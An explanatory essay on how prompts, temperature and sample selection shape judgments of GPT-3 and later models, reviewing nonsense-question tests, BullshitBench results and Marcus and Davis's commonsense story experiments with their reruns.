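# How prompts shape the quality of language model dialogue, and why people judge the same model so differently

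## How a prompt turns a language model into a conversation partner

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. The model always starts from existing text, called the prompt, which includes what the user typed and any instructions, examples and earlier turns of the conversation. The text it then produces is called the completion.

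A language model's output depends heavily on its prompt, which makes the model hard to judge. Since mid-2020, when OpenAI first let outsiders try its model GPT-3, people have tested the same model within weeks of each other and formed opposite opinions of it. Some had written different prompts, while others had used different settings or looked at a different selection of outputs. Telling these cases apart requires a rough idea of how a model produces a reply.

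### Predicting the next token

Language models handle text in units called tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters, as Shanahan (2022) explains in *Talking About Large Language Models*. For any stretch of text, the model computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. A sampling procedure picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model computes again from the longer text. If x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

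$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(y_i \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

If the three tokens of a reply have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 at their respective steps, the reply has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Every factor depends on the prompt x, so changing the prompt can shift the odds of the last word as well as the first. Each factor after the first also depends on the reply's earlier tokens, so a strange word near the beginning makes strange words later on more likely. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) reports an extreme version of this in GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. For nearly every phrase they tried, each repetition raised the probability of another, so the text could fall into a loop.

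The model follows this procedure for any text, not only questions. In Shanahan's example, the prompt is "The first person to walk on the Moon was". The model predicts which words usually follow that sequence in human writing, and "Neil Armstrong" is a good reply in the same sense that "little star" is a good reply to "Twinkle twinkle". A base model, which is trained only to predict the next piece of text, continues documents. If the prompt is empty, it writes as if from the beginning of a new document, according to OpenAI's technical reference.

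The user's job is then to write the start of a document that would naturally continue with the answer. A bare question may be a poor start because, as Shanahan points out, a question followed by its answer in one line of prose may not be a very likely sequence. Plays and film scripts, however, are full of labelled lines in which one character asks and another answers. So the user might write: "Question: What is 2+2? Answer: 4. Question: What country is south of Rwanda? Answer:". The most likely next word is "Burundi", which looks to the user like an answer. But quiz pages rarely stop after two questions, and Jozdien (2023), writing on the forum LessWrong, described base GPT-3 continuing after the answer with new questions of its own and starting to repeat itself after a few lines. A person or a program therefore has to cut the text off after the answer.

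The drift is easier to see without the labels. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, as if continuing a teacher's worksheet. When asked about the purpose of a list in a snippet of code, it produced four lettered options, as in a multiple-choice exam. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behavior, but they did not pick among the outputs. Both completions are reasonable continuations of a page that might exist somewhere, but they are useless as replies.

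### GPT-3 and the few-shot prompt

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens of text, mostly from web pages, with the rest from books and Wikipedia. Its context window, the most text it can take into account at once, is 2,048 tokens.

The paper mostly studies what happens when the prompt contains solved examples of the task. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt contains one example, and a few-shot prompt contains several. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100, about as many as the context window would hold. The model's parameters stay fixed, so the examples affect the output only as part of x in the formula above.

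Including examples in the prompt can raise a model's score considerably. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. On another collection, WebQuestions, it scored 14.4% with no examples and 41.5% with many. A tester who tried only the prompt without examples would have judged the same model far less capable on the same questions than one who added them. Brown and colleagues tentatively suggest that the WebQuestions questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike the training data. If so, the examples helped partly by showing the model the expected form of an answer.

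Brown and colleagues' results on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to predict the last word of a passage, make this explanation more convincing. Nothing in the passage indicates that exactly one word should follow, so the model also gives probability to longer continuations that are valid English. When they rewrote the items as fill-in-the-blank sentences and put solved ones in front, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. With only one solved item, however, it fell to 72.5%, lower than with none. They guess that a model needs several examples to recognise the pattern. Adding help to the prompt therefore does not always improve the results, and the choice and order of the examples also matter.

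For ordinary questions OpenAI suggested a ready-made prompt of five solved ones, which Lacker (2020) used in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*.

### Temperature and best-of sampling

The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a separate step chooses one. Holtzman and colleagues showed that searching for the most probable text works badly for open-ended writing. They gave GPT-2 the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns. Searching for a highly probable continuation produced text that ended up repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling straight from the probabilities produced a ramble about Bolivian cattle and lunch. They attribute the rambling to the tail of the distribution, which holds tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but whose combined probability is not negligible. If the tail holds 1% of the probability at every step,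 a reply of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one token from it. Their solution, nucleus sampling, samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share.

Temperature is an older and simpler control over how random the choice is. The model gives each token k a score u, and the temperature t divides the scores before they become probabilities:

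$$p_k=\frac{e^{u_k/t}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/t}}$$

Suppose that only two words are possible after the question about Rwanda, "Burundi" and "Uganda" (which lies to the north), and that at temperature 1 the odds are 4 to 1 for Burundi. These numbers are invented, but dividing the scores by t always raises the odds to the power 1/t.

| Temperature | Odds | "Burundi" | "Uganda" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
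| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% | 5.9% |
| 0 | always the likeliest | 100% | 0% |

(At 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software just takes the likeliest token.)

Someone who asks once at temperature 1 has a one-in-five chance of getting the wrong country, and might decide the model is bad at African geography. At temperature 0 the same model gets this question right every time. But if the odds had been 4 to 1 for Uganda, temperature 0 would have given the wrong answer every time, and the user would not have seen that the right one had a one-in-five chance. In fiction or small talk, where no single word is correct, a low temperature mainly reduces variety.

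Best-of sampling means producing several completions and keeping the one that scores highest. OpenAI's interface scores completions by log probability per token and allows up to 20 candidates, with a default of 1, which means no selection. Averaging per token keeps long replies from scoring lower just because of their length. A two-token reply with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 is slightly more probable as a whole (0.25) than a four-token reply at 0.7 each (0.24), but the longer reply scores higher because its average token is more probable. The score measures how probable the text is under the model, not whether it is true or interesting. A person who generates five replies and posts the funniest is also selecting, but for humor rather than probability.

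### What training and developers took over

Writing careful prompts was a lot of work for someone who only wanted a question answered. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes GPT-3 as a model that users could coax into tasks with carefully engineered prompts, and announces InstructGPT, a set of new default models that need much less prompting effort.

An instruction-tuned model is a language model trained further to follow requests and act as an assistant. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from GPT-3 in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good replies to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these, using some 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a separate model to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, they used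 reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher score, with the predicted preference as the score.

Contractors preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to those of GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt in 71%. The few-shot prompt came from a small contest in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the text that best got GPT-3 to follow instructions. That hour or so of work roughly doubled how often contractors preferred GPT-3's outputs, from about 15% to 29%, but most of the gap remained. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their test prompts, which came from users of earlier InstructGPT models, probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. But the results were much the same on prompts that people had written for GPT-3 itself.

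OpenAI thinks the training mostly "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do rather than adding new abilities, because it used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training. Jozdien agrees. Such a small amount of training is only indirect evidence, but the code question also supports this view, since Ouyang and colleagues mention that GPT-3 does answer it about half the time.

An experiment at the AI company Anthropic shows how a written prompt can be trained into a model. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) turned a base model into a passable assistant by placing 14 invented conversations in front of every request. Two of the researchers had written the conversations without much planning. They came to 4,600 words, more than twice what GPT-3's context window could hold (Anthropic's models had a window of 8,192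 tokens). The researchers then used a method they call context distillation, training a model so that its predictions without the conversations matched the original model's predictions with them. The conversations then no longer had to be included in each request, which freed space in the window.

Developers also add their own text when the model is used. Shanahan describes an early form, a hidden opening that introduces a conversation between a user and a clever AI agent and includes a couple of questions with their answers. The software then adds the user's question to the end. The modern equivalent is the system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer that users usually do not see.

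Current assistants still work by continuing a document. As Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe in *The Persona Selection Model*, the software inserts the user's message into a transcript of a dialogue, and the model completes the assistant's turn. Training has changed which completions are probable. In Askell and colleagues' setup, the model ended a reply by producing the label that opens the human's next turn, and that label served as the signal to stop. A base model would have gone on to write the human's turn as well.

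### Model, setup and sample

When people call GPT-3 good or bad at conversation, they may be judging the model, the setup, or the sample. The model is the trained parameters. The setup is everything around the model in a test, including the hidden prompt, the sampling settings, and any tools and filters. The sample is the particular outputs they saw. People rarely say which they mean, and the term "large language model" adds to the confusion because, as Shanahan notes, it has become a common name for both the bare model and the whole product built around it.

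The code question illustrates the difference. Ouyang and colleagues printed a single completion, the four lettered options. They gave GPT-3 no examples and no instruction beyond the question. A reader who saw only that page could easily, but wrongly, conclude that the model cannot explain a simple piece of code.

Even if people agreed on all three, some disputes would remain. The contractors who compared outputs for Ouyang and colleagues had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, and they agreed with one another 73% of the time. Untrained people with their own ideas of a good conversation would presumably agree less.

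A model's successes and failures can be evidence of its capability or its reliability. Capability is what a model can do under the best prompt anyone has found, and reliability is how often it succeeds under the prompts people ordinarily write. GPT-3 could answer the code question, but its reliability was about 50% when someone simply asked it.

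## The nonsense questions put to GPT-3

In July 2020 Kevin Lacker, a software engineer with early access to GPT-3, wanted to know how close it was to passing a Turing test, in which a judge questions a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine. He began every session with OpenAI's ready-made prompt, which *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* prints in full. The prompt contains five questions: what life expectancy is in the United States, who was president in 1955, which party he belonged to, who was president before George W. Bush, and who won the 1995 World Series. Each comes with a correct answer, written as a full sentence that reuses the question's wording.

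GPT-3 answered correctly that a giraffe has two eyes and a spider eight. When Lacker moved on to questions that nobody would normally ask, it kept answering in the same way, replying that his foot has two eyes and that the sun and a blade of grass have one each. It gave three as the number of bonks in a quoit. When Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it replied that it did.

GPT-3 also gave direct answers to questions with a false premise. Lacker asked who was president of the United States in various years before the country existed, and GPT-3 named William Penn for 1700 and Queen Elizabeth I for 1600. Lacker thought these were good guesses in a sense, because each had been in charge of something connected with America around that time.

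Lacker concluded that GPT-3 could hold a normal conversation but was not quite able to call a question nonsense or say "I don't know". He also warned that a different prompt can change the model's behavior drastically, and that OpenAI's prompt contained no nonsense questions. Five sensible questions with direct answers look like a quiz, so the model will probably answer a sixth question directly too, even if it is nonsense.

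### "Yo be real"

Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied to Lacker on Twitter that everything depended on the text before the conversation. He added an introduction to the prompt, describing a conversation between a human and a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and included two examples of nonsense questions. With this prompt, GPT-3 rejected the question about bonks.

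Cammarata had not tried many prompts and thought he might have been lucky. Arram Sabeti therefore tested the idea on a larger set of questions in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020). He first reran Cammarata's prompt at temperature 0 and looked at the probabilities of the first token. For the question about bonks, the most likely token was "yo" at 35.91%, followed by "A" at 17.50%. When Sabeti typed in the "A", GPT-3 completed the sentence as "A quoit has two bonks."

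At temperature 0 this prompt produces a rejection every time, which makes the rejection look certain. At temperature 1 the reply would begin with "yo" only a little more than one time in three, and with "A" about one time in six. The remaining 47% of replies would begin in other ways, some of which presumably also lead to an answer. Two people could have used Cammarata's prompt on the same day and disagreed about whether it worked.

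For his main test, Sabeti wrote a longer prompt with 13 solved examples, eight with ordinary questions and five with nonsense questions. He kept the temperature at 0. He removed each test question before adding the next, so that an early mistake could not affect later answers.

| Type of question | Example | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Common factual | What is the capital of California? | 10 of 10 |
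| Less common or more complicated | Why do humans need to sleep? | 8 of 10 |
| Physically impossible | Can I walk to Mars? | 6 of 6 |
| Unknowable | What have I got in my pocket? | 5 of 10 |
| **All sensible questions** | | **29 of 36** |
| Random characters | i43iiu3098w09fwjij4? | 2 of 2 |
| Made-up words | Who farpaored the galamoord? | 2 of 2 |
| Real words without meaning | Can you sneeze carpet jingle? | 5 of 5 |
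| Category errors | How much does red weigh? | 5 of 6 |
| **All nonsense questions** | | **14 of 15** |

"Correctly" here means only that GPT-3 treated a sensible question as sensible or a nonsense question as nonsense. It rightly treated all six questions about physically impossible things as sensible, but answered four of them wrong, saying, for example, that one can walk to Mars and that a bulldozer fits inside a breadbox. The only nonsense question it treated as sensible was how to calculate the volume of a square, which Sabeti notes people also get wrong.

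The most impressive results are pairs of questions that differ by a single word. GPT-3 answered that a chicken has two eyes but rejected the question of how many eyes a foot has, which it had answered for Lacker. It answered a question about a cow's kidneys but rejected the same question about a pencil's. None of these questions was in the prompt, so GPT-3 must have used something it had learned about feet, chickens, pencils and cows, though that could be as little as which words tend to appear together.

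Other results make the model look much less discerning. When Sabeti asked how a computer hard drive works, GPT-3 replied "yo be real", with twice the probability of the next option. He noticed that only two examples in his prompt began with "How", and both were nonsense, one about sporkling a morgle and the other about jumping from Hawaii to seventeen by rainbow. In the prompt, then, "How" was a sign of nonsense. He added two sensible examples, on changing a tire and on how a radio works, and asked again. GPT-3 now explained that a hard drive stores data on a spinning disk, and "yo" was no longer among the ten most likely first tokens.

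Sabeti's total of 29 includes this question as a success. On the first attempt the count was 28.

He then took the nonsense examples from his prompt and rewrote them as sensible questions, changing as little as he could. GPT-3 rejected most of them:

- "How do you spackle a wall?" was a near miss, with "yo be real" only slightly ahead.
- Three questions about rainbows in Hawaii all failed, including why the state has so many, which has an answer that is easy to find online.
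- "Where do people learn to play piano?" and "Where do I learn to play piano?" both failed, because the prompt contained a question about where rocks learn to play it. "How do I learn to play piano?" got the answer "Practice."
- The square root of 16 caused no trouble, although the prompt had a question about the square root of banana.

That is two out of eight. Sabeti reports these results but leaves them out of his totals, along with five sensible control questions that GPT-3 accepted. With all 13 included, GPT-3 recognised 36 of 49 sensible questions, or 73% instead of 81%. The difference shows how much the score depends on which sensible questions a tester thinks of asking. The lower figure isn't more correct, since Sabeti chose the rewrites to be difficult.

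### Hofstadter's questions

The dispute started again in June 2022, when *The Economist* published *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. In the essay, Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, disagreed with people who had begun to suggest that artificial consciousness was near. His evidence was GPT-3's answers to nine questions that he and his colleague David Bender had asked it. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported for the second time across Egypt, and GPT-3 answered October 2016. It also answered that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that a violin will break into four parts if someone drops a jelly bean on it.

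Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 has no idea that it has no idea what it is saying. In his view, GPT-3 has no concepts behind its text. It draws on an enormous amount of absorbed writing, and babbles at random when asked about something that writing doesn't cover, such as a grain of salt landing on the Andromeda galaxy. He thought most users missed this because they asked easy questions whose answers were already in public text.

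The essay gives the questions and answers but not the prompt, settings or model version. The version matters because by 2022 the name GPT-3 covered several models. Lacker and Sabeti had used the original base model, but OpenAI's default was by then text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version that let users simply describe the task.

A LessWrong user called rictic did so within days. Davis (2022) quotes the whole prompt, which asks the model to answer questions about things that actually happened and to reply "yo be real" to nonsense. Rictic flipped a coin to decide whether each question would be real or nonsense, kept the default settings and published the first and only attempt. GPT-3 separated Hofstadter and Bender's questions from the real ones. Rictic also pointed out that one of their questions, about the world record for walking across the English Channel, was less absurd than it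 looked. In 2015 a Sudanese refugee had walked nearly all the way through the Channel Tunnel.

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski made a cleaner comparison by asking the same questions with and without the warning. In *Large Language models and the reverse turing test* (2022), he first told GPT-3 only that it was a highly intelligent question-answering bot. It answered that Barcelona hosted the 1992 Olympics, that the record for walking across the Channel was 10 hours and 33 minutes, and that the bridge's second trip across Egypt was in 1978. He then added one line saying that the bot replies "Nonsense" to nonsense questions. GPT-3 gave the same answer about the Olympics and replied "Nonsense" to the other two questions.

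Sejnowski concluded that GPT-3 is not clueless when it has a suitable prompt, but his first run supports Hofstadter's view that the invented details are babble. Hofstadter had received 18 hours and 33 minutes for the Channel and 2016 for the bridge. If two runs invent different dates for the same event, GPT-3 has no settled false belief about it and is just filling in a plausible date. Hofstadter was right about that, but he had a weaker case for saying that nothing in the model could distinguish these details from facts.

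### Nonsense or just unusual?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that rictic's prompt was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. "Yo be real" is a natural reply to a meaningful question that nobody could be expected to answer. So Davis allowed three kinds of reply: the answer if GPT-3 knew it, "I don't know" if the question was meaningful but GPT-3 didn't know the answer, and "yo be real" if the question was nonsense. He included an example of each, then asked GPT-3 about 25 questions and published them all.

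As Davis had predicted, GPT-3 called some meaningful questions nonsense, such as whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system (there are nine muses and eight planets) and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It also replied "I don't know" to questions that are easy for a person, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, or whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. It gave a real answer to only seven questions and got five of them right. Davis concluded from this very small sample that GPT-3 seemed to do better than chance at telling the three categories apart, but was certainly not reliable.

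Nearly all of Davis's questions were meaningful, though, so his test can show that GPT-3 rejects too many questions but very little about how often it accepts nonsense. Sabeti's results fit Davis's suspicion quite well, since the errors there also mostly involved sensible questions that were unanswerable or looked odd. Sejnowski found something similar when he asked for explanations. GPT-3 called "How tall is an ant?" nonsense, on the grounds that ants come in a variety of sizes. That answer was partly due to the prompt, which told the bot to say "nonsense" also when a question had no clear answer.

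Davis also ran some of his questions with rictic's original prompt, which did not mention "I don't know". GPT-3 still called the same questions nonsense, but it gave wrong answers to those that had previously got "I don't know". A tester whose prompt only lets the model answer a question or call it nonsense will therefore count some of the model's ignorance as false confidence.

Readers of rictic's post tried the prompt themselves and got conflicting results. In one reader's transcript, GPT-3 returned "yo be real" when asked who Warren Harding's great-grandparents were, and again when asked how big the house was where the nineteenth-century writer Lysander Spooner grew up. It returned "No" when asked whether coelacanths from Africa and Indonesia can interbreed, which nobody knows. The reader decided that GPT-3 was probably a very sophisticated database lookup. Another reader got "yo be real"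 in response to a multiplication with many decimal places, and thought GPT-3 was confusing nonsense with questions that people rarely ask.

Gwern Branwen, an essayist whose collection of GPT-3 prompts Lacker had recommended in 2020, reran the first reader's questions. At the default temperature of 0.7, GPT-3 answered the question about Harding with three different couples over several tries, and once with "yo be real", so the first reader had seen only one of several possible answers. Gwern then switched to temperature 1 with the best of 20 completions and went through the rest of the list. GPT-3 replied that there was no record of a tunnel from Madagascar to Africa or of the size of Spooner's house. It also replied that nobody had tried to breed the two kinds of coelacanth, so the answer was unknown. But when asked whether ten elephants fit into a Tesla, it called the question nonsense,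 whereas the first reader had got a correct "No".

Gwern concluded that GPT-3 had the ability and that bad sampling had hidden it, partly because one bad answer in the transcript makes more of them likely. The rerun was better overall, but I would not call it decisive evidence of knowledge.

It changed both the sampling and the earlier answers, so it cannot show which change helped. The last five replies also contain the words "There is no record of", and the later ones may be repeating the first. One answer that Gwern counted as correct was wrong in both transcripts. GPT-3 said the ginkgo tree has 40 chromosomes, but the first reader later looked it up and found 12 pairs, or 24.

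### What a warning gives away

Another reader argued that all of these reruns made the task much easier than Hofstadter had. Nonsense questions are rare in the text that GPT-3 learned from, so without a warning the model should start with a very high probability that a question makes sense. Overcoming that assumption takes an understanding of the subject. A well-prepared student can spot a trick question in an exam, but one who doesn't understand the material will assume that the teacher had something in mind. A prompt that mentions nonsense raises its probability from the start, so the model can identify a nonsense question from much weaker clues.

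Bayes' rule gives a measure of how much easier the task becomes. If N means that a question is nonsense, S that it is sensible, and q is the question itself, then

$$\frac{P(N\mid q)}{P(S\mid q)}=\frac{P(N)}{P(S)}\times\frac{P(q\mid N)}{P(q\mid S)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, before the model sees the question. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical the question is of nonsense than of sense. The reader guessed that the prior is about 1 in 10,000 without a warning and about 1 in 3 with one, and asked what it would take to be 80% sure that a question is nonsense, which means odds of 4 to 1.

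| Situation | Prior odds of nonsense | Likelihood ratio needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1 to 9,999 | 4 × 9,999, or about 40,000 |
| Warning | 1 to 2 | 4 × 2 = 8 |

The figures are guesses, but the second fits Sabeti's test well. After he added the questions about tires and radios, 5 of the 15 examples in his prompt, or one in three, were nonsense.

Reaching a ratio of 8 does not require much understanding. The reader mentions simple tricks, such as noticing that a sentence contains words from distant subjects, like "prime number" and "Obama", or words that hardly ever occur together, like "transport" and "Egypt". Without a warning, a clue of that strength would raise the probability of nonsense from 0.01% to only 0.08%.

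Sabeti's counts allow a rough check. GPT-3 rejected 93% of his nonsense questions and 19% of his sensible ones, so a "yo be real" was about 4.8 times as likely after nonsense as after a sensible question. Without the unknowable questions, the share of sensible questions it rejected falls to 8% and the ratio rises to about 12. Both ratios are in the region of 8 and far below 40,000. These are averages, and a string of random characters is surely much stronger evidence than a question about the weight of red. But a test with 36 sensible questions could not have demonstrated a ratio of 40,000, which would take tens of thousands of sensible questions with almost no false rejections.

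Some readers replied that GPT-3, without a warning, is not trying to work out whether a question makes sense. The author of the objection answered that it predicts what people write, and people often object to nonsense, so it does have to predict whether a person would object here. Both sides have a point, because the reply depends on two probabilities: that the question is nonsense, and that whoever is answering on this particular page would say so. Suppose the first is 99% but the page looks like a quiz in which the answerer plays along nine times out of ten. GPT-3 would then usually print an absurd answer to a question that it had, in effect, classified correctly. (These numbers are invented too.)

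Hofstadter's test cannot distinguish between these two explanations. GPT-3 did not object to nonsense when nobody had told it to, which is a failure of reliability because most users would not think to include a warning. But this does not show that GPT-3 had no concepts. As Sabeti remarks, nobody can prove that GPT-3 lacks an ability, because a slightly different prompt may work much better. The tests with warnings show that GPT-3 could tell blatant nonsense from ordinary questions, though Davis's results suggest that it relied partly on how unusual a question was. A better test, which none of these testers tried, would have made clear in the prompt that the speaker objects to nonsense, and then asked thousands of sensible questions for each nonsensical one.

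Hofstadter's opinion of the technology changed. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* collects remarks from a 2023 interview with him.

### Nonsense questions in 2025 and 2026

Training can make a model more likely to object to nonsense even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users reported that it handled Hofstadter's examples correctly without being told that some questions might be nonsense. Testers have since switched to nonsense that is harder to spot.

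The largest recent collection is BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev. Its second version has 100 questions from software, finance, law, medicine and physics, all using real terminology in a structure that looks legitimate. AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"* quotes a question about how much of the variance in a company's quarterly earnings comes from the font weight of its invoices and how much from the colors of its financial dashboards. Three language models grade each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or accepted nonsense, and they agree about 80% of the time.

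Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published results for models up to early 2026. The share of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring highest. Anthropic's improvement was recent and abrupt, since Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 43%. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 reached 78%. OpenAI's models improved from 12% for GPT-4o to 48% for GPT-5.4. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 48%, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell to 37%. Arena thinks the results point to specific choices in training, because neither model size nor extra reasoning explains the differences well.

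For several families of models, reasoning at length before replying made the results worse. Arena suggests that training for reasoning rewards a model for solving whatever problem it gets, so it spends the extra effort constructing an answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) supports this with a broader test of 20 models on questions that have unknown answers, false premises or missing information. Training for reasoning made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer. A carefully written system prompt helped but did not solve the problem.

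A model can notice the nonsense in a BullshitBench question and still score low. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* describes a reply by Gemini 2.0 Flash to a question about the "fiduciary intensity" of a company resolution. The model stated that this was not a standard legal term, then proposed a definition and built a scoring system on it. All three judges gave it zero. Whether that is fair depends on whether one wants to measure what a model notices or what it does about it, and the choice can change a score a great deal. In May 2026, petergpt added the chat version of GPT-5.5 to *BullshitBench v2*, the benchmark's online repository, with 34 clear pushbacks and 39 partial challenges. Its score is 34% if only clear pushbacks count, and 73% if every reply that noticed something wrong counts.

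The 100 questions also include no sensible ones, so a model that rejected every question would score 100%, and the mistake that Sabeti found with hard drives and pianos would not show up.

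## The commonsense tests of Marcus and Davis and their reruns

In August 2020 Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tested GPT-3 by having it continue short stories they had written about everyday situations. They broke each story off where most adults could say roughly what happens next. OpenAI had put off their repeated requests for access, so a colleague who had it, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them.

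MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator* presented six of the failures to the public. In the first, someone absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything because of a cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns only correlations between words, and that nobody should trust its advice on mixing drinks or moving furniture.

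### The same prompts at two settings

Marcus and Davis (2020) also published all 157 runs behind the article, from about 80 prompts, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. Summers-Stay ran most of the prompts twice, once at temperature 0 and once with the settings he preferred for his own work (temperature 0.7, nucleus sampling at 90%, and a penalty on tokens already used in the text). Marcus and Davis called a continuation a success if it was reasonable, a failure if it was clearly unreasonable, and flawed if it was nearly right or only barely possible. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed continuations.

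The article does not mention the settings. For two of its six stories, the run at the other setting had gone well.

| Story | Continuation in the article | Temperature | Other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | The drinker dies | 0 | Failure |
| A dining table wider than the doorway | The host saws the door in half | 0 | Success |
| A lawyer with a stained suit and a clean bathing suit | The lawyer wears the bathing suit to court | 0 | Failure |
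| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | "I have a lot of clothes." | 0 | Not run |
| A present for Jack, who already has a top | "He will get a top." | 0 | Failure |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | Someone founds a cremation association | 0.7 | Success |

In the successful run about the table, the host has to take the table apart. In the one about the lemonade, the cigarette butt gets stuck in the glass and the narrator breaks a straw trying to fish it out. The article links to a full list that includes both runs, but it prints only the sawn door and the cremation association.

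Such disagreements were common. Summers-Stay ran 75 prompts at both settings, and counting the labels gives four different scores for the same model on the same prompts.

| What counts as solving a prompt | Prompts solved |
|---|---|
| Success at temperature 0 | 45 of 75 (60%) |
| Success at temperature 0.7 | 23 of 75 (31%) |
| Success at either setting | 50 of 75 (67%) |
| Success at both settings | 18 of 75 (24%) |

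The higher temperature did worse partly because one odd event can make a whole story fail. In one prompt, a sack of potatoes lies on top of the flour that a baker needs. At temperature 0.7, GPT-3 correctly had the baker move the potatoes, but it then added that someone had stolen the butter, so Marcus and Davis called the answer a failure.

A space at the end of a prompt could change the result. In one prompt, 38 of 60 potential jurors go home, "resulting in a jury of". GPT-3 continued with a page number and ended up with a jury of thirty-five. Marcus and Davis then noticed that the prompt ended with a space. Without the space, and still at temperature 0, GPT-3 gave the correct number, 22. They attribute the error to the way GPT-3 divides text into tokens. Most of its word tokens begin with a space, so a prompt that ends with a space looks unlike nearly all the text it was trained on.

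The labels also involved some judgment, so another pair of graders would probably have reached a somewhat different total. When a diner without a spoon asked a neighbor to share one, Marcus and Davis called it a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. But they accepted the statement that a photograph of four composers must date from the 1920s, while noting that the late 1910s were also possible.

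### AI Dungeon as a stand-in for GPT-3

Marcus and Davis called their totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be difficult, and the list contained near-duplicates. They had also tried prompts beforehand on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones the game answered reasonably. They kept no record of the dropped prompts.

Gwern took the totals more seriously. In Gwern's reading, Marcus and Davis had collected AI Dungeon's failures, and the real GPT-3 then solved half of them, so the game was a poor substitute for the model. GPT-3 succeeded in 71 of 157 runs, slightly less than half, but it solved more than half of the prompts if success in either setting counts.

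The game's setup differed from plain GPT-3 in several ways. Latitude, the company that made the game, had trained the model further on text adventures, where surprise matters more than good sense. The software passed on only about the last 1,000 tokens of the story, blocked certain tokens and cut off replies at chosen points. Players could not use best-of sampling or control the whole prompt. The game also worked better with stories in the second person, which is why so many of the test prompts use it. Marcus and Davis had therefore adapted their wording to the game before testing plain GPT-3.

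Latitude used the older GPT-2, not GPT-3, for the first reply to a custom opening, to stop people from using the game as a back door to GPT-3. A LessWrong user who did not know this asked a character about a dilemma in which pressing button B would save people. When the user built up the conversation one turn at a time, seven of ten replies chose B and the other three gave no answer. When the user pasted in the same conversation as a single opening, only five of ten replies made sense, and only one chose B, after first saying A. The user concluded that GPT-3's answers depended strongly on how a conversation had reached that point, but a simpler explanation is that GPT-2 answered the pasted conversation.

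Marcus and Davis do not describe how they entered their stories. If they typed each one in as a custom opening and judged the first reply, they were screening with GPT-2.

### Choosing questions because they failed

GPT-3 would probably have solved many of the screened prompts even if AI Dungeon had run the same model, because a model that gets a question wrong once will often get it right on another try.

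Suppose a model has a 90% chance of correctly answering each of 50 questions and a 30% chance for each of another 50, so its average score is 60%. A tester asks every question once and drops those the model gets right, about 45 of the easier questions and 15 of the harder ones. The tester then asks the remaining 40 again and keeps only those the model gets wrong a second time.

| Questions kept | Easier (90%) | Harder (30%) | Total | Expected score if asked again |
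|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 50 | 100 | 60% |
| Wrong once | 5 | 35 | 40 | 37.5% |
| Wrong twice | 0.5 | 24.5 | 25 | 31.2% |

If pᵢ is the chance of a correct answer to question i, the expected score after k failures in a row is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^k}{\sum_i (1-p_i)^k}$$

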